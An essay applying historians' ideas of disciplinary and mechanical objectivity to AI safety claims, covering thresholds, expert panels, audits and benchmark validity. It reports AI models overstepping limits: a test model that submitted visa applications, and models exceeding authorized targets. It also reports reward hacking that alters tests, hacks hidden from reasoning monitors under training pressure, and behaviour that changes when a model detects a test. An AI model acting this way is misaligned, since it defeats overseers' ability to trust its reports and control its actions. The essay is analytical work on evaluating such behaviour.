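# Disciplinary and Mechanical Objectivity and the Trustworthiness of Peer-Judged AI Safety Claims

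## What are disciplinary and mechanical objectivity?

Disciplinary and mechanical objectivity are two grounds for calling a claim objective. A claim has disciplinary objectivity when the competent members of a research community agree on it. It has mechanical objectivity when someone reached it by following explicit rules, often numerical ones, that leave little room for personal judgement. The historians Allan Megill and Theodore Porter worked out the contrast in the mid-1990s, while writing about science, accounting and government. Applying their terms to claims about AI safety extends their work, which did not address AI.

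Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model and says that the model cannot give serious help to someone making a weapon. Most people cannot check this claim, because they cannot use the model before its release and would not know dangerous advice from useless advice. So the company has to give them a reason to believe it, and it could do this in two ways.

The company could commit to a cutoff score before any testing. It writes 200 questions about the difficult steps in making the weapon, along with an answer key, and decides not to release the model if it gets 40 percent or more of them right. A program asks the model the questions and marks the answers. The model scores 31 percent, so the company releases it without relying on anyone's opinion of the model, at least at that stage.

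Or the company could bring in eight specialists who know how such weapons are made and where amateurs usually fail. They read the model's answers, spend some days working with it, and conclude that it would not get a novice past the steps that matter. The reason to believe the company is then the agreement of experts who have examined the model, rather than a cut-off score.

An *AI safety claim* is a statement that an AI system, or the way people use it, does not pose a specified harm beyond a stated level. The company's statement is one, though it is still vague because it doesn't define how much help counts as "serious help." An *evaluation* is a test or study of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the 200 questions or the specialists' sessions. A *threshold* is a result fixed in advance that triggers a decision, such as the 40 percent mark for withholding the model. A claim is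 *peer-judged* when people accept it mainly because qualified people examined the evidence and found it convincing. A real company would probably mix the two methods, since specialists might write the questions and the panel might want to see the score, but the methods are easier to understand separately.

### Megill's four senses

"Objective" has meanings other than disciplinary and mechanical. In the essay collection *Rethinking Objectivity*, Megill (1994) distinguished four senses: absolute, disciplinary, dialectical and procedural. He argued that the last three must supplement and partly replace the absolute sense.

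Absolute objectivity is the "God's eye view", knowledge of things as they are from no particular standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's account of how people arrive at this idea. They first notice that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then notice that the same qualities act on other things too, and can exist when nobody is perceiving them, so a thing's true nature need not resemble its appearance. Finally, they try to conceive of that nature without relying on any viewpoint. For example, a room can feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same. In the weapon case, the absolute question is whether the model really could help, whatever any test or panel concluded. There is presumably a fact about that, but nobody can compare the claim with it directly.

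Disciplinary objectivity asks the knower to be a trained member of a field and to answer to that field's standards, which may differ a good deal from the standards next door. High-energy physics is an example. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*, refereed publication and quantitative technique are quite secondary among the leading researchers there. What assures them that a result is reliable is their own finely graded assessment of one another. (The technical work underneath, which people of lower status carry out, is as disciplined as anyone could wish.)

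Dialectical objectivity, unlike absolute objectivity, requires the knower to engage with an object rather than withdraw from it. On this view, the object becomes knowable through the knower's dealings with it, and the knower's skill helps produce the knowledge. For example, an anthropologist learns what a custom means by living among the people who keep it and having them correct her mistakes. The closest equivalent in AI testing is perhaps a tester who spends weeks with one model and changes her approach as she learns how it responds.

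Procedural objectivity means that a procedure gives the same result whoever carries it out. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013, first published in 2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of a multiple-choice exam, which any marker with the answer key will score the same way. The company's 200 questions are this type of exam, taken by the model.

### Porter's contrast, and two uses of "mechanical"

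Porter approached objectivity through the history of statistics and administration. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argues that all scientific knowledge depends on "agreement within a culturally-defined body of competent practitioners". Practitioners reach this agreement through skill, negotiation, judgement and trust, much of it unspoken, and in normal scientific work hardly anyone objects. This private kind of knowledge works best in tightly knit groups. A larger audience needs something more public and explicit, which rules and numbers can provide. Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance".

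In *Theodore Porter*, the profile on his university's website, Porter describes a mechanical form of objectivity as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective". He sees it in fields where a result means nothing until it has passed a statistical test at a level chosen beforehand, and he describes that insistence as a gesture towards public accountability. The company's 40 percent mark looks like another such gesture. Porter's historical explanation of why experts submit to such rules centres on distrust.

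Porter's contrast matches two of Megill's four senses fairly well. Agreement among competent practitioners is disciplinary objectivity. Mechanical objectivity is very close to procedural objectivity, and Douglas treats them as one idea, keeping Megill's word because she thinks it describes the idea better. The emphasis differs slightly, since "procedural" stresses that the outcome should be the same for everybody, while "mechanical" stresses the restraint on judgement. Loosely written rules may restrain everyone who follows them and still lead two people to different answers.

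No real procedure is entirely mechanical, either. Porter says that following rules is always a matter of degree, that accountants make many unannounced judgements in what looks like routine computation, and that it usually takes other experts to decide when someone has broken a rule. The weapon test would also require judgement. Someone would have to decide whether a half-right answer earns a mark, and whether a run still counts if the marking program crashes on question 150.

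"Mechanical" also has an older and narrower use than Porter's. In 1992 the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison used "mechanical objectivity" for an ideal that took hold among makers of scientific images in the nineteenth century. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they describe a search to replace the maker's own will and discretion with "the invariable routines of mechanical reproduction". For example, an illustrator preparing an anatomical atlas could draw an ideal skeleton, straightening a rib that is crooked in her specimen. Under the mechanical ideal she keeps the rib crooked, or preferably has a camera record it, because straightening it would put her own idea of a skeleton in place of the specimen.

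Daston and Galison describe scientists who make images and guard against their own interpretations and wishes, while Porter's officials are usually answering to other people who suspect them of favouritism or of making things up. Douglas identifies several parts of the image-makers' ideal: following rules to shut out personal interpretation, restraining one's own wishes, and believing that interpretation would get in the way of reliable results. Porter's meaning shares only the rule-following, but that is enough overlap for writers to slide from one meaning to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, introduces Daston and Galison's term straight after describing how the Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would no longer depend on political bargaining. That rule concerns money rather than images, and it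 is mechanical in Porter's sense, which is how the word is used below.

The meaning of "disciplinary" has also changed. In a more recent book that Syndicate discusses, the philosopher Guy Axtell uses "disciplinary objectivity" for a view that allows different standards of knowledge in different contexts and does not require anybody to agree.

### What rules and agreement leave open

Douglas shows that using a threshold instead of a panel does not make the answer neutral. A procedure can remove the judgement of the individual who carries it out, she argues, but this only moves the values into the procedure. Rigid rules determine which inputs matter, and may force people to disregard evidence they would otherwise think relevant. Such procedures also tend to have set thresholds, and whether a threshold is in the right place is itself a value judgement.

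If the company lowered the 40 percent threshold to 20, it would sometimes hold back a harmless model, losing money and depriving its customers of a useful tool. If it raised the threshold to 60, it would sometimes release a dangerous model. Testing can't determine how many needless delays are worth one avoided disaster, but choosing 40 assumes an answer. Choosing the questions also involves a value judgment. A written exam doesn't measure the help a model might give over weeks of patient troubleshooting, so whoever settled on an exam decided, perhaps without noticing, that this sort of help matters less. Douglas adds, however, that writing a procedure down may make its values easier to see. People can argue about a published threshold more easily than about a hunch.

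People can also reach agreement in different ways. Douglas calls it *concordant* objectivity when competent observers, each judging alone, say the same thing. One polls the observers without any debate, and if they differ there is no concordance. She calls it *interactive* objectivity when the participants have to argue with one another and find out why they disagree. This includes sharing data and repeating each other's experiments, and the philosopher Helen Longino has set out conditions that such criticism should meet.

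The company's panel could work either way, through sealed verdicts or discussion. Suppose the eight specialists submit sealed verdicts, and seven say the model is safe while one says it isn't. If the standard is strict unanimity, the poll has failed, and it doesn't show why they disagreed. In a discussion, the dissenter could explain that the model helped her with a purification step the others hadn't thought to try. They could then try it and find out whether she had misjudged how useful the help was or they had missed something. Unanimous sealed verdicts would still be impressive, however. Douglas suggests that agreement counts for more when no procedure pushed people towards it, since they had more opportunities to differ.

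None of this guarantees truth. Discussion helps to expose one person's biases, but a group may not notice an illusion that all its members share, or shared values that lead them all to overlook the same thing. Choosing the participants is therefore a large part of the problem, and Douglas finds a tension in that choice that she does not think anyone can remove. The participants need enough competence and common ground to have a useful argument, but if the bar for competence is very high and very uniform, they will be much alike, and their agreement will be weaker evidence. This is a practical worry for the weapon panel, because the people who understand such weapons may well have trained in the same few places.

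The company could try to avoid these problems by using both methods, and a low score with a unanimous panel does sound better than either alone. Douglas has a separate name, *convergent* objectivity, for the confidence people gain when several lines of evidence lead to the same result, but she requires the lines to be independent. If the specialists mainly read the model's answers to the same 200 questions, a flaw in the questions affects both the score and the verdict, and the company has something closer to one piece of evidence than two. If they worked with the model in their own way and had not seen the score, the agreement between panel and test is much stronger evidence.

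### Is disciplinary objectivity only authority?

Outsiders can't follow the experts' reasoning and didn't choose the experts, so disciplinary objectivity may look to them like being told what to think. Centemeri, in *The “conventional” objectivity of public space*, quotes Porter's remark that in public affairs "reliance on nothing more than seasoned judgement seems undemocratic". Some institutions have built this suspicion into how they rank evidence. Centemeri cites a set of cancer guidelines, an example she takes from the sociologist Laurent Thévenot, that ranks randomized clinical trials first and expert consensus fifth.

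The objection is partly right, because people can easily agree without good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people could settle every factual dispute by ruling that the person of higher social rank is always correct. That would produce plenty of agreement but no reason to believe any of the rulings. Yet the rule would also be perfectly explicit, and anybody could apply it with the same result. So a procedure can rest on bare authority about as easily as a panel's judgment can, and a 40 percent threshold that the company will not explain is an example.

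Either kind of objectivity differs from bare authority only if someone has given a basis for trusting it. Douglas says that calling something objective always carries the force of "I endorse this and you should too". This call for trust is most valuable when its basis is clear. A company that says only "independent experts agree" asks for trust without giving a basis. It could give one by saying who the eight specialists were, who picked them, what they were allowed to see, whether they judged separately or discussed the question together, and what happened to anyone who disagreed. An outsider who knows nothing about weapons can still learn a lot from the answers. For example, they would see a problem if seven of the eight worked for the company.

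Even on this reply, the outsider still depends on other people, because someone has to say who counts as competent, and Douglas admits that competence is hard to define. The philosopher Ian Hacking would have preferred to drop the word "objective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought calling a result objective adds about as little as putting "it is true that" before "the cat is on the mat", and that people should ask instead whether someone has controlled for particular sources of error. Inkeri Koskinen, replying to him, keeps the word and uses it for roughly that purpose. On her account, people call a practice objective when they have reason to rely on it because it averts errors that come from human failings, such as wishful thinking or a bias the whole group shares.

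The company's two methods guard against different failings. A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for the company to lower its standard once it has seen the score and has a release date to meet, but it does not help if the questions were badly chosen. The specialists might well notice bad questions, but they have no fixed standard to keep their judgment from shifting if they like the company, are tired, or do not want to be responsible for delaying the launch.

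## Why are experts made to replace judgement with rules?

Porter argues that experts replace judgement with rules because outsiders push them to. He points out that social and biological researchers adopted statistical tests before physicists did, which suggests that fields don't take up numbers and formal methods simply by imitating physics as they mature. The people keenest to write down rules of method have usually worked in fields with little prestige and many critics. Porter thinks they did it because people inside and outside the field didn't trust them.

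In most of his cases, a group of experts makes decisions that affect other people's money or safety. Some of those people begin to doubt that the experts are deciding fairly, but they can't check, because the experts' reasons lie in their training and experience. Unless the experts have enough standing to decline to explain themselves, every use of discretion looks arbitrary, even when the judgement is sound. Their best defence is then to follow a rule that outsiders can inspect. On this account, a rule can replace expert judgement without giving better answers, as long as it is easier to defend.

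Porter's simplest example is tax. If a government asked people to contribute their fair share, they would dwell on their hardships and on everything they had already done for society. A body of "accountant-kings" who decided what each person owes might do a better job than the tax code, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Hardly anyone can imagine living under such a system, so people put up with the code.

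Experts also benefit from the rule. Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge of Quantification*, quote Porter's remark that objectivity "lends authority to officials who have very little of their own". An official who can point to a formula is harder to accuse of favouritism than one who relied on personal judgement.

### The American accountants

Companies that sell shares to the American public publish audited accounts. Few shareholders can understand them, and experts know that legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. An auditor who has spent weeks inside a firm could presumably tell investors a lot by writing what she thinks of its prospects.

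In the 1920s and 1930s, some powerful American accountants wanted to keep room for that kind of judgement. Government regulators were campaigning for standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in the accounts. The accountants argued that investors can never learn enough from numbers alone, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on the profession. They largely lost, and the profession created its own standards board because otherwise the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that oversees the share markets, would have dictated everything.

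Suppose a firm bought land for $50,000 in 1910, and the rule is to record land at the price paid. The accounts still show $50,000 in 1935, though an accountant who knows the town might value the land at ten times that. Another accountant who knows the town might disagree, and an investor in a distant state couldn't tell which of them was right, or whether the firm had pressured either of them. The $50,000 is a poor guide to what the land is worth, but anyone can check it against the receipt.

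Accountants also had their own reasons to withhold their judgement of a client. Porter notes that an auditor would find it awkward to announce that a client was close to bankruptcy, and that investors would be likely to sue over a favourable opinion that proved wrong. The rules that took away accountants' discretion therefore also protected them from some of the risk of using it.

Two other groups of experts resisted similar demands. In Victorian England, some insurance companies had collected premiums for years and then failed, and politicians wanted an explicit way to identify the sound ones. Experienced actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, replied that no formula could do this and that uniform rules would produce uniform errors. They also argued, according to Issues in Science and Technology, that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly. They got their way, and regulation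 continued through informal, private understandings.

The other group, the French state's civil engineers, came under pressure to turn their judgements about public works into rules. In a review of Porter's book, Hagendijk reports that Porter attributes their successful resistance to their organisation as a professional elite, firmly integrated into a centralised state.

Without these contrasts, the thesis might be circular. If the only evidence of the American accountants' weakness were that they gave in, then saying they gave in because they were weak would explain nothing. The French engineers help because a historian can establish their place in the state without first asking whether they accepted rules. Still, there are only a handful of cases, and the person who proposed the thesis chose them.

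### The Army engineers and the Kings River

Porter's other main case is cost-benefit analysis, which he traces to public engineers rather than economists. The US Army Corps of Engineers built flood defences and waterways. The congressional committees that oversaw the Corps rarely looked hard at its calculations, because their members wanted projects for their own districts.

From 1936, the Flood Control Act required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise construction. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* quotes the act as counting benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue", which gave the engineers wide discretion over what to include. Little changed at first, but the government was also spending far more on water projects than before, and the spending attracted opponents.

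Electricity companies objected to competition from public dams, and railways objected to competition from canals. They sent representatives to the hearings, which had until then been cosy, and made the Corps explain how it had estimated future freight and what interest rate it had assumed. The interest rate can decide whether a dam gets built. Suppose a dam costs $20 million and yields benefits worth $1 million a year for 50 years. At an interest rate of 3 percent, those benefits are worth about $25.7 million today, or about 1.29 times the cost, so the dam passes. At 5 percent, they are worth about $18.3 million, or about 0.91 times the cost, so it fails.

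The opponents won few of these fights, but their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend a number by saying its engineers thought it was about right. The engineers therefore had to spell out their methods.

A worse problem came from inside the government. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the dry western states, and both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive written for this case assigned the job according to the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. This mechanical rule did not settle the dispute, because each agency had its own way of measuring benefits and the two methods gave contradictory results.

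Congress backed the Corps and President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau. With Congress and the president divided, local interests joined in, including large and small farmers who stood to gain from different answers. By 1940 the process was out of control, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that they could prevent a repeat only if all the agencies measured costs and benefits the same way. They drew up uniform methods under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget, and later of the courts, and recruited academic economists to help apply them. In exchange, the agencies gave up some of their independence.

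The Kings River dispute was between two agencies with different sets of rules. Each could say that it had followed a procedure, and neither had a reason to accept the other's.

Distrust explains why the agencies needed a common method better than it explains what went into the method. Banzhaf (2009), in *Objective or Multi-Objective?*, describes a split among the economists who took up cost-benefit analysis in the mid-twentieth century. Some thought their job was to give decision-makers facts, while others thought it could include value judgements. Their disagreement reached a crisis in the 1960s, when the federal Water Resources Council introduced a version of the analysis with more than one objective. Banzhaf concludes that philosophical differences can drive technical details. This is compatible with Porter's account, but it means that political pressure is only part of the explanation.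 Porter similarly concedes that psychologists and sociologists had good scientific reasons to use statistics, because they were studying whole populations.

### What the rules cost

Once a rule exists, people with something to gain look for ways around it. Tax accountants find and stretch loopholes, the tax authority issues volumes of new regulations to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in those. Porter doesn't think this makes the rules worthless, but the tax code keeps growing, and so does the number of professionals needed to manage it.

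Economists benefit when rules conceal their judgement. Porter says they can work close to political power because people assume they add nothing of their own, and he calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". In the dam example, the person who picks 3 percent rather than 5 percent decides whether a valley floods, but the decision looks like arithmetic.

Anyone can in principle check the arithmetic, but as Di Fiore and colleagues note, disputing a number with another number takes resources that ordinary citizens don't have. The Corps's challengers were railways and power companies, which could afford their own experts. A farmer whose land the planned reservoir would flood had the same right to question the interest rate, but he probably didn't know that it was worth questioning.

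Experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may also make worse decisions, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's worry that experts whose real reasons are too technical for the public will invent other reasons to show it. That would be dishonest, but the experts would still be acting on their real reasons. Nguyen thinks the result can be worse if experts are monitored closely enough, or come to believe in the monitoring, because they will then stop doing anything they can't justify in terms a non-expert would accept.

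One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, its key measure was overhead, the share of donations that a charity spends on running itself. Low overhead sounds like a sign of honesty, and any donor can understand it. But charities need staff and offices to operate, and those competing for better ratings cut their internal spending until they had too few people to work effectively. A director who knew she needed another accountant risked a lower rating if she hired one.

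Nguyen accepts that experts left alone may use their freedom badly. He says that trusting them to work out of sight frees them to use their full skill, but also to be "selfish, nepotistic, biased, and careless". The British style of regulation that the actuaries defended also had failures. The government kept no database of the cattle and herds affected by "mad cow" disease, and did not have to justify this to suspicious outsiders. Issues in Science and Technology blames the epidemic largely on government complacency, including this failure.

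Nguyen thinks close monitoring makes most sense when the stakes are high, the experts are likely to be corrupt or biased, and the people monitoring them are careful and well-meaning, though he doesn't offer a formula for the right balance. He also distinguishes disclosing information to the public from disclosing it to other experts. Other experts can follow technical reasons, so the person under scrutiny has less need to replace them with simple ones, but the public then has to trust the second group of experts.

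### Do AI companies fit the pattern?

Events in the United States in late 2026 allow a rough test of Porter's thesis, though he didn't write about AI companies. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

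Officials soon showed signs of distrust. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that a new government task force on AI had taken its first action because of an incident at Anthropic. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in mid-October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

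At a December 3 meeting, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, by December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

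Some of this looks like the accountants' story. Officials doubt that the experts can police themselves, and the experts agree to outside checks and written standards. The threat is similar too, since the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accountants set up their own board to keep a federal agency from writing the rules, and the AI companies may hope their internal standards will do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence in the technology, which is close to what the regulators of the 1930s wanted for company accounts.

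But Porter's thesis is about groups too weak to refuse, and these companies are among the most powerful in the world. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Regulators did not treat the accountants this way. The companies may have more in common with the Victorian actuaries, who persuaded the government to settle for an understanding. On Porter's account, a group in that position should keep most of its discretion, and so far the companies seem to have done so. They have agreed to have standards, but the published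 commitments don't specify what the standards must contain.

The evidence is also harder to obtain. A railway had its own figures on freight and could use them to attack the Corps's estimates. Outsiders have no independent figures on an unreleased AI model, and much of what they know about released ones comes from the company's own tests. An auditor could narrow this gap, but only with enough access to look for things the company has not chosen to show. The experts who judge the model may also work for the firm that profits from releasing it. By Nguyen's criteria, this is a good case for close monitoring, even if some of the companies' experts would make better decisions without it.

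AI auditing also lacks agreed categories for what to count. Financial auditors work with categories such as assets and debts, and their profession has spent decades settling what belongs in each. Under the December commitments, the controls are supposed to ensure that AI models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and much depends on what counts as "unexpected". Suppose one company records an incident only when a model gets into an outside system, and another records every attempt. The first might report 2 incidents in a year and the second 40, even if the second company's models behaved better. If each company writes its own standard, auditors could confirm that all six had followed their own rules, but the public would still be unable to compare them. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation had the same trouble on the Kings River, even though they agreed to measure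 benefits in dollars.

The order of events can't show that distrust caused the commitments. The companies had already promised audits when Gold reported the visa incident, so the report can't have prompted the promise, although the incident may have helped bring about the deadlines. The companies might also have wanted audits to reassure customers, to head off a stricter law, or because some of their own staff thought audits would find real problems. The evidence of pressure is better for accountants, because leading accountants argued publicly to keep their discretion and then lost it. Similar evidence for AI would have to show what the companies asked to keep out of the accord and whether the government made them include it.

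## How far can rules and measurements establish that an AI system is safe?

Rules can settle how a model performed on a particular test, often beyond serious dispute. People still have to use judgement to decide whether that performance means the model is safe.

### From a test to a safety claim

A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon has to name the harm, choose the tasks, decide how to score them, set a threshold, run the test, and then decide what to do.

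Someone has to decide what counts as harm, because no rule can define it. "Serious help" might mean telling a novice something he couldn't find in a library, or it might mean saving an expert three months. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to write down a precise definition before they develop or run any tests, which lets others see what they chose.

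The tasks are a sample of all the questions a weapon-maker might ask. If the company had a complete list, it could use a rule to draw 200 at random. Nobody has that list, so specialists write the questions they think matter.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically. Testers often use another language model to mark written answers, and the International Network recommends comparing its marks with human marks on a representative sample. The automatic marks are then only as reliable as the human judgement they are checked against.

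Setting the threshold requires a value judgement, as Douglas argued, but comparing 31 with 40 afterwards does not. Running the test is also fairly mechanical, but someone has to decide how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, and whether to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous questions. Suppose the company left the safeguards on and the model refused 80 of the 200 questions. The marking program counts refusals as wrong answers, so the model's 62 correct answers give it a score of 31 percent, even though it got 52 percent of the 120 questions it answered right. A user who got around the safeguards might get much more out of the model than the score suggests.

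Under its rule, the company should still release the model, because 31 is less than 40. Anyone who had read the transcripts would want to stop and rerun the test, which would mean using judgement to overrule the procedure.

### Why use tests at all?

An outsider with the same questions and the same version of the model can repeat the test, and should get something close to 31 percent whether or not she trusts the company. If she gets 55 percent, she has found a problem she can show to other people. She can't repeat a panel's judgement in the same way, because if a new panel disagreed with the old one, it might be hard to say why.

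Tests also allow comparisons that would be difficult to make from impressions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. Experts who disagree about whether this is a good test would still find it hard to dispute which model did better on it.

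A threshold set in advance may be the most valuable part, because a company eager to release a model can't relax it as quietly as a panel can relax its standard. If the company published its 40 percent threshold in March and the model scores 43 in June, it can release the model only by breaking its rule or changing it in public. Preregistration, which the International Network considers best practice, goes further by having testers plan their experiments and even draft the report before they start work on the model.

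### What 300 clean trials show

A result of 0 percent sounds like the best possible news, but its meaning depends on how many trials there were. Suppose a company gives its model 300 tasks and the model never oversteps its instructions. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the model would have a 0.99 chance of getting through each trial. Its chance of getting through all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. So the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. (This isn't the same as a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 1 percent. It means that a model with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would produce such a clean record no more than about one time in twenty.)

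If a model passes every trial, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Twenty clean trials show only that the rate is below about 14 percent, while 3,000 lower the limit to 0.1 percent. Passing 300 trials gives a limit of 1 percent, which can still allow many failures. A model that oversteps in 0.5 percent of tasks has about a 22 percent chance of passing all 300. If people then gave it a million tasks a day, it would overstep about 5,000 times daily.

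The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the company wrote 30 tasks and ran each one ten times, and the model does much the same thing whenever it sees the same task, then the company has closer to 30 trials than 300, and the limit rises to nearly 10 percent.

Anybody can check this arithmetic, but it can't show that the 300 tasks resemble real use. Customers may give the model jobs that last for days or passwords it shouldn't have, and some will try to make it misbehave. The model may also behave differently if something in the task suggests that it is a test. The International Network warns about this and adds that a model may notice it is being tested without saying so. In that case, running 3,000 trials instead of 300 would only give the company a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

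### Do the tests measure what they should?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models. They found the benchmarks by filtering 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, first with keywords, then with a language model and finally with human readers. 29 experts answered detailed questions about each benchmark's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

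About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which often test for qualities such as "harmlessness", were a common example. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

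Leaving out the statistics can change a decision. If the weapon exam's 200 questions are a random sample, a score of 31 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the model is probably below the 40 percent threshold. With 50 questions, the margin would be about 13 points. The true figure could then plausibly be as high as 44 percent, and the company couldn't be confident that its model was under the threshold.

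Some flaws also have different consequences in a safety test. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release about the review, gives the example of a logic puzzle whose answer must follow a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks less capable than it is. This is unfair to the model in an ordinary benchmark, but in a test of weapons-related capabilities it would make the model look safer.

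The benchmarks in the review come from research papers published up to 2024, so the figures may not describe the tests that companies now run before a release. The reviewers also had to use a good deal of judgement. For the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So even experts examining a mechanical test can disagree about what is wrong with it.

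*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81 percent tested only for known risks defined in advance, and 68 percent used single exchanges, although people often talk to a model for much longer. For 79 percent, the main or only measure was a pass or fail rate, which can count an insult and a usable recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of harm.

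A model's failure rate on a test also differs from its risk in use, which depends on how often people ask for dangerous things. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 2 percent of dangerous questions, and each receives a million questions a day. If one question in 1,000 is dangerous for the first model, it gives 20 harmful answers a day. If one in 10,000 is dangerous for the second, it gives 2. Yu and colleagues use estimates of how common such requests are to show that real systems with similar scores can differ by about this much. A company can't learn from the test how often users will make dangerous requests, and before release it may have to guess.

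### The same model with two scores

Testers can agree on the questions and still get very different results. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 measures ability rather than safety, but tests for dangerous abilities face the same difficulty.

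ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, explains the difference. In the standard setup, every model plays through the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize, which runs the test, thinks both scores are informative, the standard one for comparing models under the same conditions and the adapted one for showing what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

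Suppose ARC-AGI-3 tested for a dangerous ability, with a threshold of 80 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra would count as safe to release under the standard setup and much too dangerous under the adapted one. Both results would be repeatable and would come from following the rules.

The company's incentives would also be different for a weapon test. The Decoder reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup. The low scores puzzled OpenAI, which investigated and described what it found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A company has a strong reason to investigate when its model looks less intelligent than it is. If a model does badly on a weapon test, the company can release the model, so it has much less reason to look for settings that would triple the score. The setup for such a test should probably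 be the strongest one a determined user could put together, and somebody has to judge what that is.

### When the number improves and the behaviour doesn't

Training can also raise a model's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut, such as altering a test so that its faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers can catch some of these shortcuts by reading it, but only as long as the shortcuts continue to appear there.

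Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure directly on the written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent, so anyone counting them would have thought the problem was shrinking. But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks the model carried out silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

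These percentages measure different things. The 61 percent is a fall in how often certain words appeared, not in the number of hacks. The 11.2 and 36.4 percent are shares of the hacks, so they don't measure how many of the model's solutions were hacks. If the 26 percent rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to about 80.

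In a comparable run after Google had removed the training process's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, though one small run is too little to estimate how large the effect would be in other models. Similarly, the charities that cut their overhead to please donors got better ratings while their work got worse.

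### Can better rules fix this?

Better rules can fix many of these problems. Bean and colleagues regard the weaknesses they found as fixable, and the International Network's guide offers remedies for several of the problems above. It advises testers to report the uncertainty in their results, record every setting, keep full logs, and read transcripts for refusals and cheating. It also advises them to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another set they haven't looked at, to avoid prompts that work only on the first set.

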